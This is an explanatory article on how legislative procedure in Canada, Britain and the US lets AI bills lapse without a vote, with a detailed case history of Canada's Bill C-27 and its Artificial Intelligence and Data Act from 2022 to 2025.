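# Why AI bills die in legislatures: bundling, prorogation and procedural delay

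## How a bill becomes law, and how it can lapse without a vote

A bill is a proposed law that must pass through a fixed series of stages in a legislature before it takes effect. Over the past several years, legislators in many countries have introduced bills to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), covering matters such as safety testing, disclosure and liability for harm. Most of these bills never became law, and most of those failed without a vote on their merits. A committee did not act on the bill, the session ended first, or the AI rules were part of a larger bill that failed. Canada's Bill C-27, which a minister tabled in 2022 and which lapsed in 2025, is the fullest example.

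Most US state bills stall gradually rather than lose a formal vote, and it can be hard to tell when one is dead, according to *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, a guide from the American government-relations firm MultiState. So the lapse of an AI bill is weak evidence that legislators objected to AI rules in particular. It matters more who could have stopped the bill, at which stage, and whether stopping it took a vote or only inaction, since a vote can put names on the record and inaction usually doesn't.

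### Through a Westminster parliament

Canada and Britain share the Westminster system, in which ministers sit in parliament and control most of its time. Suppose a Canadian minister wants a law requiring companies to test high-risk AI systems before selling them. According to *The Legislative Process*, a chapter of the official manual of Canada's House of Commons, the minister gives 48 hours' notice and the bill's title goes on the order paper, the official list of pending business. The title can stay there until the minister chooses to introduce the bill.

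First reading is a formality. The Speaker declares the motion carried without debate or vote, and the text becomes public under a bill number.

At second reading, members debate the principle of the bill rather than its wording and then vote, and a majority can reject it outright. Opponents can also move a "hoist", an amendment to postpone the reading by three or six months, which removes the bill for the rest of the session if it passes. Members have moved scores of hoists, and only four have succeeded, each time because the government wanted to dispose of a private member's bill (one whose sponsor is not a minister). The House has never adopted a "reasoned amendment", which declines the reading for a stated reason. The government can delay a bill much more easily, because it chooses the order in which the House takes up government bills, and one that no minister calls for debate does not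 advance.

The bill then goes to a committee, which hears witnesses and debates, amends and votes on the bill clause by clause. Members may speak as often and as long as they wish unless the committee has voted to limit debate. The committee can reject every clause and send back little more than the bill's number, but its amendments cannot go beyond the principle that the House approved at second reading.

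The committee has to report the bill back to the House, but it decides when, unless the House or its standing orders set a deadline. This discretion matters when a bill is short of time, and committees have occasionally stopped work on a bill without reporting it at all. Any member can propose a motion ordering the committee to report by a certain date, so a majority of the House can get a bill out of committee. Government bills have no general deadline, but a committee has 60 sitting days to deal with a private member's bill, plus a single extension of 30, after which the House treats the bill as reported without amendment.

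At report stage the whole House considers further amendments, and the sponsor must then move that the House accept the bill as it stands. If the sponsor does not make that motion, the bill drops off the order paper, so a government can abandon its own bill without a vote. Third reading is the final vote in the House, and a defeat there ends the bill.

The Senate takes the bill through much the same stages, and the Commons cannot dictate the Senate's timetable. If senators amend the text, the two chambers exchange messages to try to agree on a version. If they can't, the bill may stay on the order paper until the session ends. Once both chambers pass the same text, a representative of the Crown gives royal assent and the bill becomes an act. No sovereign has refused assent since 1707, so this step is a formality in practice.

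Britain's process is nearly identical. The Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* sets out the same five steps in each House, from first reading to third, followed by agreement between the Houses and royal assent. But the upper chamber has less power to block a bill. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Carrying over Bills* (2024) explains that, under the Parliament Act 1911, a bill that the Commons passes in two successive sessions can in certain circumstances become law without the consent of the House of Lords.

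### Through the US Congress

The same bill would meet more obstacles in the US Congress, where no cabinet controls the timetable. Any member of either chamber may introduce it. In the House of Representatives, the Speaker refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The Senate normally refers it only to the committee whose subject predominates. An AI bill that touches consumer protection, criminal law and government purchasing could therefore go to several committees in the House and one in the Senate.

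The committee's chair then decides whether the committee takes up the bill. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, so most get no formal attention, and the chair can leave a bill alone without holding a vote. If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses discuss the bill's strengths and weaknesses. The markup, the American equivalent of clause-by-clause review, is normally the step that matters. At this meeting, members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. Committee votes are therefore a poor guide to how much opposition bills faced, because most bills that would have lost never reached a vote.

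A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar of measures eligible for debate, where many bills stay until they expire. In the House, leaders of the majority party decide what comes to the floor, so they can stop a bill simply by not scheduling it. To bring a bill up quickly, they can use "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. Otherwise they ask the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, to write terms of debate for the bill.

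The Senate works differently, because its rules give a simple majority no general way to end debate. A simple majority can pass a bill, but it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to get to that vote. Senators limit debate through a process called cloture, which starts when at least 16 of them sign a motion. The Senate votes on the motion two session days later, and if three-fifths of all senators agree, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote. Supporters may have to do this once to bring the bill up and again to finish it. Forty-one senators can therefore block a bill by prolonging debate or threatening to, a tactic called a filibuster.

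A failed cloture vote is recorded as a vote on ending debate, so a senator can help stop an AI bill without voting against it. Often there is no vote at all. The quick way to bring up a bill is by unanimous consent, and when a senator tells the majority leader in advance that they would object (a "hold"), the leader may decide that the bill is not worth the days of floor time that cloture would take. Nominations need only a simple majority to end debate, and certain budget bills also avoid the 60-vote requirement under a separate statute.

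The threshold may not last. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reports that President Trump has pressed Senate Republicans to abolish it for legislation, and that some have put their positions in writing under the pressure. Democrats, who are about to retake the Senate, are split over reform, according to Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) describes five approaches they are weighing, but Trump's veto could leave even the most sweeping without practical effect until 2029.

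Both chambers must then pass identical text. They can trade amended versions until they agree or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, and either chamber can let the other's bill die by not taking it up. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely happens.

### What happens when a session ends

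A bill can run out of time without being defeated, and the rules on this differ a good deal between countries. In Canada and Britain, parliament can stop sitting in three ways. An adjournment is a break within a session. Prorogation formally ends a session without an election. Dissolution ends the whole parliament, and a general election follows.

| | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Adjournment | Bills keep their place | Bills keep their place |
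| Prorogation | Government bills lapse; private members' bills from the Commons continue | Bills lapse, except government bills with an agreed carry-over |
| Dissolution | All bills lapse | All ordinary public bills lapse |

In Canada, the Crown prorogues Parliament on the advice of the prime minister, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *The Parliamentary Cycle*. The prime minister can therefore end every unfinished government bill at once, along with the committees studying them, without a vote. The government only has to table a document in the new session giving its reasons. Prorogation has had almost no effect on private members' bills since 2003, so a backbencher's AI bill would survive a prorogation that ended the government's own AI bill.

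A bill that lapses at prorogation can still be reinstated in the new session at the stage it had reached. The House can agree to this unanimously or adopt a motion after notice and debate. The bill has to be in the same form as before, as shown by the wording of one such motion in the House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Peter Milliken 2001*, where the Speaker called the practice "not uncommon". A majority government can therefore recover its bills, while a minority government needs help from another party. After dissolution, a minister who still wants the bill has to introduce it again in the new House, starting from first reading.

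Britain handles the same problem in advance through carry-over, which lets a bill continue into the next session. A minister has to propose it before the old session closes. According to UK Parliament's *Carrying bills over to another session*, only government bills that started in the Commons qualify, and each can be carried over only once. A carried-over bill has 12 months from its first reading, which the House can extend. The Lords have a looser practice for bills that begin there, and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel counted only four uses of it. In two of those cases, the Lords carried over a sentencing bill and a bill for the Birmingham Commonwealth Games in 2019, but both fell weeks later when Parliament was dissolved for an election.

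The decision to carry over a bill "is ultimately a political judgment", according to the drafters' manual. The time limit is also flexible. In January 2021 the Commons gave the Environment Bill two years instead of one. This flexibility is useful because sessions vary in length. A session usually lasts about a year, according to UK Parliament's *Prorogation*, but the most recent one to finish ran from July 2024 to April 2026, as Vaz (2026), a member of Parliament, noted. A bill introduced in the first months of that session would have reached the 12-month limit before the session ended.

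The United States has no real counterpart to prorogation. Each Congress lasts two years and normally holds two annual sessions, and bills keep their status from the first to the second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016). Bills lapse only when the last session of that Congress adjourns for good. A sponsor must then introduce a new bill in the next Congress, starting again at referral. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and AI bills still pending then will lapse. After the November election, members can keep working until that date in a lame-duck session, including those who lost their seats. That session ran into January in eight of the nine Congresses up to 2024, according to the Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)*.

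Most state legislatures have far less time. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular session in even-numbered years, according to MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates*. Alabama's legislature gets 30 working days within a 105-day span, according to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*, and New Mexico's 2026 session lasted 30 days. But Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania sit all year. An older count by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) found that 38 states limit session length, 28 of them in their constitutions. Many states also set deadlines during the session for bills to clear a committee or chamber.

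Whether a bill can carry over into a second year depends on the state. MultiState counts 23 states that allow carry-over and 27 that require bills to start again each session. Its 2026 guide, however, says "more than half" of states have carry-over rules, so the split is probably close to even.

### Omnibus and must-pass bills

The account above assumes that a bill contains only AI rules, but these rules often share a bill with other matters, such as privacy law or a defence budget. This practice, called bundling, takes two main forms.

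An omnibus bill enacts or amends several distinct laws and normally passes or falls as a whole. Since 2017, Canada's House of Commons has used a narrower definition, which covers only government bills that change or create more than one act and either have no common element or link unrelated matters (Barnes and Bédard, *Omnibus Bills*, 2022). The Speaker can group the clauses of such a bill by theme so that members vote on each group separately at second and third reading. Members still debate a single bill, so separate votes don't free one part from a delay over another. The House can divide the bill itself, but this takes agreement or a lot of pressure. In 1982, it split an energy bill into eight after the opposition refused to come in for a vote and the bells calling members to the chamber rang for more than two weeks.

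A must-pass bill is one that legislators feel bound to enact, such as the annual US defence authorization, so people try to attach other provisions to it. The term is political and has no fixed procedural meaning. The tactic works because Senate amendments usually do not have to concern the same subject as the bill. The House of Representatives has a stricter rule, but it can waive that rule when it sets the terms of debate for a particular bill. In Canada, an amendment that goes beyond the scope of the bill is out of order after second reading. Ministers there therefore do most of the bundling when they draft a bill, whereas in Congress it can happen late, in an amendment or in the final negotiations.

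### Four explanations

AI bills may fail for several reasons. One is bundling, where AI rules that might have passed share a bill with something that could not. If so, AI rules should do better in bills of their own, although must-pass bills are also bundles and exist partly because bundling can help provisions pass. Another possible reason is that the few people who control agendas (committee chairs, floor leaders and ministers) block the bills. In that case, some bills with visible majority support should never reach a vote. A third is that bills run out of time. If so, the bills that lapse should still have been moving when the session closed, and more time should have saved them.

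The last of the four explanations is political choice. On this view, a government or majority that wanted an AI law would have found floor time for the bill, ordered it out of committee or revived it in the next session, and procedure is only how it let the bill die. This explanation is the hardest to test. In many cases some majority could have saved the bill, but its inaction doesn't show whether it opposed the bill, was indifferent to it or had more urgent things to do.

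## Canada's Bill C-27, from its tabling in 2022 to its end in 2025

Bill C-27 seems at first to fit all four explanations. It put AI rules in the same bill as privacy law, one committee held it for 20 months, and it lapsed when the prime minister chose to prorogue Parliament. It was also the government's second attempt at the privacy law, after an earlier version without an AI act failed in 2021.

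### The privacy bill of 2020

Canada's main privacy law for businesses is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which dates from 2000. On 17 November 2020 Navdeep Bains, a Liberal minister, tabled Bill C-11 to overhaul it. The bill contained two acts. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have set new rules for how companies handle personal information, and the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal for cases under those rules.

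The House debated C-11 on only three days, the last on 19 April 2021, and never voted on it, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-11, 43rd Parliament, 2nd session* (2020). The bill died after 271 days, when Parliament was dissolved on 15 August 2021, and never reached a committee.

### What AIDA would have required

The Liberals came back from the election without a majority. On 16 June 2022 their industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, tabled C-27, which contained new versions of both privacy acts and, as Part 3, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The *Bill C-27 summary* from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), presents the three acts as one package to strengthen privacy law, create rules for responsible AI and advance the government's Digital Charter.

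In *Regulating AI in Canada*, a critique of the bill, law professor Scassa (2023) writes that the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) surprised many people. The prime minister's instructions to Champagne in December 2021 had stressed data protection and fair competition online, and their only specific mention of AI concerned standards, research and innovation. Throughout AIDA's time in Parliament, critics complained that the government had not consulted the public.

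AIDA would have applied to the private sector and not to government institutions. Its main duties fell on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, who would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm and biased output, and monitor whether those measures worked. They would also have had to keep records, publish a description of the system, and give notice if it caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act. Some duties were not limited to high-impact systems. Anyone responsible for an AI system would have had to assess whether it was high-impact, and separate rules covered the use of anonymised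 data.

The minister would have enforced the act and could have ordered a company to carry out its duties or stop using a high-impact system. Serious failures could have led to large financial penalties or prosecution. The act would also have made it an offence to use an AI system, or make one available, if the system was likely to cause serious harm. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but only to support the minister, as the law firm Blakes (2022) noted. Scassa pointed out that the same minister was also responsible for helping the AI industry grow.

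Much of the substance was missing from the bill, because AIDA left it to regulations that the government would write later. The biggest gap was the term "high-impact" itself, which the act did not define. Suppose a company sold software that ranks job applicants. Nobody could have told from the bill whether the main duties applied to it. The cabinet would have settled that by regulation, along with:

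- how companies should assess whether a system was high-impact
- what their measures against harm and bias had to include
- how to judge whether harm was "material"
- which breaches could lead to financial penalties
- who was qualified to audit a system

The minister would have made further regulations on record-keeping and on what companies had to publish. The government never issued these regulations, although it published a companion paper in 2023 outlining some of its plans, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025). The government did not expect the act to come into force before 2025. Such gaps are common in framework legislation, but Scassa thought the act had so many defects that Canada should scrap it and start again with a proper consultation.

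### Second reading

The House first debated C-27 on 4 November 2022, 141 days after Champagne tabled it. Five more sittings on the bill followed within six months, one on 28 November, two in March 2023 and two in April, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022).

The bill passed second reading on 24 April 2023 in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, because the House voted on AIDA separately. The Liberals had fewer than 200 seats, so both majorities included members of other parties. The House then sent the whole bill to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, which first met on it 155 days later, on 26 September.

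### Hearings without the amendments

Champagne, the first witness, told the committee that the government was ready to amend its bill in eight ways, three in the privacy act and five in AIDA, but he had no wording to show. The missing wording caused weeks of trouble. Two days later the committee voted to demand the drafts, and on 3 October Champagne sent an overview.

The overview did not satisfy opposition members, who wanted the exact legal text so that witnesses could comment on it. On 17 October, Conservative member Rick Perkins proposed adjourning until the text arrived. The argument took up 90 of the 120 minutes set aside for questioning officials, according to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*. The Liberal chair, Joël Lightbound, broke a tied vote in favour of continuing. Members then agreed unanimously to demand the text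 of the privacy amendments by that Friday. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party (NDP) called the affair "a train wreck for no reason".

The privacy text arrived on 20 October. The committee had said it could wait for the AIDA text until it began its hearings on AI, and Champagne sent that text in a letter on 28 November, with a long explanatory guide from ISED (2023). By then the committee had held ten of its 21 meetings with witnesses. Witnesses at those ten meetings could comment on the AIDA of June 2022 and on an outline of the changes, but not on the wording the government now wanted Parliament to pass.

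The hearings ended on 14 February 2024, and counts of the witnesses vary widely. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) gives 137 witnesses and 113 written briefs. A timeline by the law firm Gowling WLG, republished by Mondaq as *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), counts 69 witnesses, all officials, scholars, lawyers or people from industry. The firm may have counted more narrowly, since Attard-Frost also describes briefs from unions, artists' organisations and human rights groups, which have no category in Gowling's count.

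Gowling found that harms from AI came up in 65% of the committee's meetings, more than any other subject. The next most common subjects were the proposed privacy tribunal, at 60%, and children's privacy, at 53%.

### The AIDA amendments of November 2023

Champagne's amendments changed AIDA so much that his letter advised members to review them as a whole. The most important one filled the gap in the definition. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a list attached to the act, which began with seven classes:

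- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, what kind, at what cost and how soon
- the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that other rules already covered
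- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- helping police officers to carry out their duties

The software that ranks job applicants would now clearly have been high-impact. The cabinet could still have added, changed or removed classes by regulation, but it would have had to consider how severe and widespread the possible harms were, including effects on human rights, and whether other laws already dealt with them.

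The amendments also added rules for general-purpose systems, which the 2022 text had not covered separately. The act defined these systems as AI systems designed for use "in many fields and for many purposes", a description that would fit the models behind today's chatbots. Before first putting such a system on the market, a company would have had to assess the potential harm from any reasonably foreseeable use, take measures against it and test whether the measures worked. It would also have had to build in features for human oversight, write a plain-language description of the system's abilities and limits, and have a qualified third party assess its compliance.

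If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have had to make "best efforts" to ensure that the public could identify the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. The department chose this softer standard because watermarking, which embeds a detectable signal in the output, was still unreliable. Systems already on the market would have had to comply by a date set by regulation.

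Another rule covered AI systems of every kind. If a person could reasonably mistake a system for a human, its operator would have had to tell them promptly that it was AI. Some consumer products with a written notice would have been exempt.

The 2022 version had placed duties on whoever was "responsible" for a system, and developers worried that they would have to answer for how their customers used it. The amendments gave separate duties to those who developed a machine learning model, those who made a system available and those who ran it. An operator with reason to suspect serious harm would have had to investigate. If the system had caused serious harm, the operator would have had to report the incident to the commissioner and stop using the system until it was modified. None of these obligations would have applied to research and development before a system or model reached the market.

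Champagne also proposed expanding the commissioner's role beyond assisting the minister. The commissioner would have taken over the minister's powers of investigation, in a stronger form, and been able to carry out audits, enter premises, copy data and test AI systems. But the commissioner would have stayed inside Champagne's department, and the minister would have kept the power to order companies to fix problems, so the proposal only partly answered the objection that the same minister would both promote and police the industry.

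In his letter, Champagne told the committee that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now", because otherwise AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada "for many more years". The amendments had no legal effect yet, so AIDA's text was still the one tabled in June 2022. A minister cannot rewrite a bill once the House has sent it to a committee, so the committee would have had to adopt each amendment during clause-by-clause review.

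### Clause-by-clause review

The review began on 8 April 2024, almost eight weeks after the last hearing. The Liberals had five of the committee's eleven ordinary votes, the Conservatives four, and the Bloc Québécois and the NDP one each. The Liberal chair voted only to break a tie. The government therefore needed the support of the Bloc's Jean-Denis Garon or the NDP's Masse to pass an amendment the Conservatives opposed.

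The committee had decided to take C-27's clauses in order, so it would reach AIDA only after it had finished with privacy. A single clause of a bill can contain an entire new act. Clause 2, which started near the front of C-27, contained the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, while AIDA was in clause 39, which started on page 85.

Clause-by-clause review started slowly. The members first voted down a Conservative motion for four meetings on Canada's weak productivity, according to the minutes in the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting* (2024). As the rules require, they then postponed clause 1, which contained only the short title, and they moved on to clause 2. The first amendment, from the government, changed the numbering of a schedule. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, asked to postpone it because no one yet knew whether the bill would have other schedules. The chair replied that this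 would mean setting aside all of clause 2, which had 156 amendments, according to the transcript in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The renumbering passed six to five. The members spent the rest of the meeting on a Conservative proposal to write a fundamental right to privacy into the act, and adjourned before finishing with it.

Some of the committee's work was less divided. On 22 May it debated the definition of "sensitive" information in the seventh Conservative amendment. The transcript on openparliament.ca shows that Perkins and Garon both proposed changes to the wording, and the amended version passed by eleven votes to none.

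The ninth Conservative amendment, CPC-9, was much harder to settle. It would have moved powers from the bill's proposed privacy tribunal to the Privacy Commissioner, an existing independent official. The Conservatives thought the tribunal would add a layer of bureaucracy. Opposition parties worried that it could delay enforcement and weaken the commissioner, according to a later summary by Gowling WLG (2025). The committee was considering this amendment when it met on 29 May, according to the House of Commons (2024) transcript. That was its last meeting on C-27 before the summer. In April it had agreed to begin work on a competition bill on 3 June.

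When members returned to C-27 on 19 September, 113 days later, they were still on CPC-9. They turned almost at once to a Conservative motion to study a loan programme for young entrepreneurs. Garon complained that the motion would fill the committee's agenda for weeks and keep it from working on legislation, and he suspected this was the aim. Michelle Rempel Garner, who had moved it, said she was not trying to filibuster and that the committee had a duty to examine public spending. Both speeches are in the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 134* (2024).

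On 23 September the committee agreed to pause work on the bill. Ryan Turnbull, the Liberal who led for the government, proposed two weeks on credit card fees, a subject Masse had been pressing, and a return to C-27 on 21 October. After that, no other study was to interrupt the bill until the committee had finished it. Perkins added the words "unless otherwise determined by the committee", and the motion passed unanimously, according to that day's minutes. Turnbull hoped the parties could use the time to negotiate. Masse said they seemed to be "stuck at one particular point on the tribunal", and Garon also named the tribunal as a problem, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #135 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Garon still thought they could find a way forward.

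The committee had one more meeting on the bill before the break, on 26 September, but spent little of it on C-27. Members began with a motion for documents about a federal green technology fund, which passed by six votes to five. They then returned to CPC-9. Perkins explained the amendment again, and Masse asked whether there was any point in continuing before the government came back with a new position on the tribunal. Perkins didn't disagree, and moved a study of subsidies for electric vehicle batteries. The time markings in the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 136* (2024) show that this return to the bill had lasted less than five minutes. The chair thanked Perkins for "the short intermission on Bill C-27" and soon afterwards let the officials who had come to answer questions leave.

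The committee did not return to the bill on 21 October or later. On 21 November it confirmed that C-27 would stay on hold until at least February 2025, according to Gowling's timeline. It had considered 11 amendments by then, according to the same timeline: eight from the Conservatives, two from the government and one from the NDP. Clause 2 alone had 156 proposed amendments.

In 13 meetings of clause-by-clause review, the committee did not finish clause 2, and it never debated or voted on clause 39, which would have enacted AIDA. It held no vote on the seven high-impact classes, the rules for general-purpose systems or the commissioner's new powers. It probably came closest to considering AIDA with the renumbering on the first day, because Champagne's amendments would have added AIDA's list of high-impact uses to the bill as Schedule 2.

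### The privilege debate

Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), the fund that took up the committee's time on 26 September, would soon take up the House's time too. SDTC was a foundation that used federal money to support green technology companies. The Auditor General had criticised some of its spending, and the Conservatives called it the "green slush fund". On 10 June 2024 the House ordered the government to hand over documents about SDTC, which were to go to the police, but the government did not hand over all of them.

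The power to order documents is one of the House's privileges, the legal rights it needs to do its work. When the Speaker finds a possible breach, a member can propose a motion about it, which takes priority over almost all other business until the House disposes of it. The Speaker made such a finding about the government's failure to produce the documents, and the resulting debate halted other House business, according to a summary of the proceedings on openparliament.ca (2024). The motion, proposed by Conservative Andrew Scheer, would have sent the matter to the committee on procedure. The House of Commons' *Journals, No. 345* (2024) show that the House was already debating it on 27 September, the day after the industry committee's last meeting on C-27.

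The motion only asked for a committee to look into the matter, and the Liberals said they were willing to let that happen. They accused the Conservatives of prolonging the debate to prevent it, and cited concerns from the police and the Auditor General about the demand for documents. The Conservatives answered that the government could end the standoff at any time by handing over the documents, and alleged that it was covering up corruption. Another openparliament.ca summary (2024) sets out both positions. Members could keep the debate going for a long time because each amendment, and each amendment to an amendment, gave them a new chance to speak.

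On 11 October 2024, Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, told the House of Commons that its work had been halted for more than two weeks, and blamed the government's refusal to comply (House of Commons, 2024). On 9 December, members were still debating the motion, an amendment and a further amendment to it (openparliament.ca, 2024). The House was due to rise for the winter on 17 December.

The industry committee could still meet during the privilege debate. C-27 was before the committee throughout the autumn and needed no time in the chamber until the committee reported it. But if the committee had finished in October or November, the bill's report stage would have had to wait behind the privilege motion.

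### Prorogation, and what came after

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice until 24 March. C-27 lapsed on prorogation with the government's other unfinished bills, 935 days after Champagne tabled it. The amendments the committee had adopted lapsed too, because it had never reported them to the House.

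| Stage | Dates | Days | Sittings or meetings on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabling to first debate | 16 June to 4 November 2022 | 141 | None after tabling |
| First debate to second-reading vote | 4 November 2022 to 24 April 2023 | 171 | 6 sittings |
| Vote to first committee hearing | 24 April to 26 September 2023 | 155 | None |
| First hearing to start of clause-by-clause review | 26 September 2023 to 8 April 2024 | 195 | 21 meetings |
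| Start of clause-by-clause review to last meeting | 8 April to 26 September 2024 | 171 | 13 meetings |
| Last meeting to prorogation | 26 September 2024 to 6 January 2025 | 102 | None |
| **Total** | | **935** | **40** |

These are calendar days, calculated from the dates in Parliament's record, and they include summer and winter breaks. The three stages with no proceedings account for 398 days, or 43% of the total. Some legal commentary gives different dates. DLA Piper puts the bill's introduction in late 2021, and Gowling's timeline starts the second-reading debate in April 2022, two months before the bill was tabled.

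Parliament was prorogued in January 2025 and dissolved in March. A more common mistake is to say that a dissolution in January killed the bill. The difference matters because, for some weeks after prorogation, a new session could still have opened and members could have voted to reinstate C-27 in committee, at clause 2. DLA Piper raised this possibility two days after the prorogation, but doubted that any new law would pass before the next election, which was due by late October. Dissolution removed the option, so the government's 2026 bills had to be new ones.

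## The view that combining AI rules with privacy law sinks both

Many people who followed Bill C-27 blame its failure on combining AI rules and privacy law in one bill. Gowling WLG described a "pervasive sense" in 2025 that this had hindered progress. If this view is right, the privacy reform would have done much better without AIDA, the bill's AI section, and AIDA might have done better alone too.

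### The case for separate bills

On 25 September 2023, the day before the first committee hearing on C-27, 45 organisations, academics and other experts wrote to Champagne asking for AIDA to have its own process, according to *Advocates demand proper consideration for AI regulation* (2023), a release from the civil liberties coalition ICLMG. FIPA, a British Columbia privacy group that signed the letter, said in its summary of the letter that "shoehorning" AI rules into a privacy bill would leave too little room to study them and use up time the committee needed to improve the privacy provisions.

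Two more letters followed. In December 2023, after Champagne published 38 pages of amendments halfway through the hearings, more than 25 signatories asked the committee to split off AIDA and start again with a public consultation, according to the digital rights group OpenMedia (2023). On 24 April 2024, 24 organisations and 34 individuals wrote to Champagne. They said the committee had a "daunting, perhaps impossible" task in studying both subjects in the time it had, and they did not blame it. The signatories listed in ICLMG's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024) are politically mixed, and include Amnesty International's Canadian section, a public employees' union, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (a think tank) and a firearms group.

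A combined bill also gives people who object to one part a reason to hold up the rest. The Conservative Michelle Rempel Garner made this point in November 2023, when she asked the House to have AIDA "hived off" so that the privacy provisions could proceed (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #259 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, 2023).

The privacy half of the bill was also closer to ready than the AI half. Rick Perkins, who led for the Conservatives on the committee, called the privacy parts "a modest rewrite" of the 2020 bill. AIDA was new, and Champagne had tabled it five months before ChatGPT was released. Rempel Garner compared debating it after that to debating rules for scribes after the printing press had arrived. Another Conservative, Ryan Williams, said he had asked seven witnesses to rate AIDA out of ten and that six had given it a one, though they were rating the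 2022 version.

A fairly mature privacy reform had to wait for an unfinished AI law. The NDP's Brian Masse said he had asked Champagne in 2022 to separate the two and do privacy first. In December 2024 he told the House that it should "never even have started on the AI component" before finishing privacy, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024). After C-27 lapsed, the law firm Fasken made a similar distinction in *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025). It described a broad consensus in favour of privacy reform, but thought C-27 was unlikely to return unchanged, given the controversy over AIDA.

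### Why the government kept the parts together

The government had a substantive reason and a tactical reason for combining the acts. In November 2022, according to the Speaker's summary on openparliament.ca, a parliamentary secretary argued that all three acts protected privacy and together formed a framework against the risks of AI. The secretary added that existing privacy laws did not address those risks adequately, and that members who studied the acts separately could miss some of them. This argument has some merit. A company that ranks job applicants with software handles their personal information and makes employment decisions, so both the privacy act and AIDA would have applied to it.

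The tactical reason for not splitting the bill was that more bills would mean more chances for delay. In June 2023, Kevin Lamoureux, parliamentary secretary to the government House leader, found it "somewhat comical" that the Conservatives advised the government to introduce more bills when, in his view, they filibustered every one (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*). In December 2024, he added that a split could stop one of the parts from passing at all.

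This last worry makes most sense if it is about AIDA. If privacy reform was the more popular half, attaching AIDA to it gave AIDA's critics a reason to let AIDA through. Many of those critics wanted AIDA gone for the time being. The April 2024 letter asked Champagne to withdraw it, consult widely and reintroduce it in a revised form. But the Centre for Free Expression, which signed the letter, said the aim was to return AIDA to the committee for proper study. Some supporters of a split therefore wanted AIDA to get more attention, while others wanted to stop it.

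### Two votes on one bill

The House of Commons has a rule for bills like C-27, Standing Order 69.1, which lets the Speaker put unrelated parts of an omnibus bill to separate votes at second and third reading. The rule still requires "a single debate at each stage", according to the text reproduced on openparliament.ca.

On 22 November 2022, Peter Julian of the NDP asked the Speaker to apply this rule to C-27. He argued that Part 3, AIDA, had a different purpose from the privacy acts in Parts 1 and 2. The Conservatives agreed, noting that AIDA referred to the other parts only once, to borrow a definition of "personal information".

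The Speaker ruled six days later. He accepted the government's point that all three parts shared a broad theme, the use and protection of personal information, but he did not think this was enough to prevent separate votes. He relied on a 2018 ruling in which an earlier Speaker had asked whether the rule was only for obviously unrelated matters, or also for letting members decide on distinct measures within one bill. Because there was only one cross-reference between AIDA and the rest of the bill, he ordered one vote on Parts 1 and 2 and another on Part 3.

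Members could have used these votes on 24 April 2023 to remove AIDA and keep the privacy reform, but they chose not to. If the House had rejected one part, the Speaker would have had the bill reprinted for the committee. In the vote that ended 205 to 109, the Liberals, the Bloc Québécois, the NDP and the Greens voted in favour and the Conservatives against, according to openparliament.ca. The other vote ended 203 to 112, which is too close to the first result for either the Bloc or the NDP to have switched sides as a party. The NDP had asked for a separate vote on AIDA, but it almost certainly voted for AIDA in principle.

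After both votes, the Speaker sent the whole of C-27 to the industry committee, according to openparliament.ca. He had said in his ruling that the rule's objective was "not to divide the bill for consideration purposes". The committee still had to make a single report on the whole bill, so it could not finish the privacy acts and send them back while it kept AIDA. A parliamentary secretary made the same point about the rule in a 2026 dispute over another bill, according to openparliament.ca. The Senate's rules contain nothing on separate votes for parts of a bill, according to a Speaker's ruling in Senate of Canada's *One Canadian Economy Bill* (2025).

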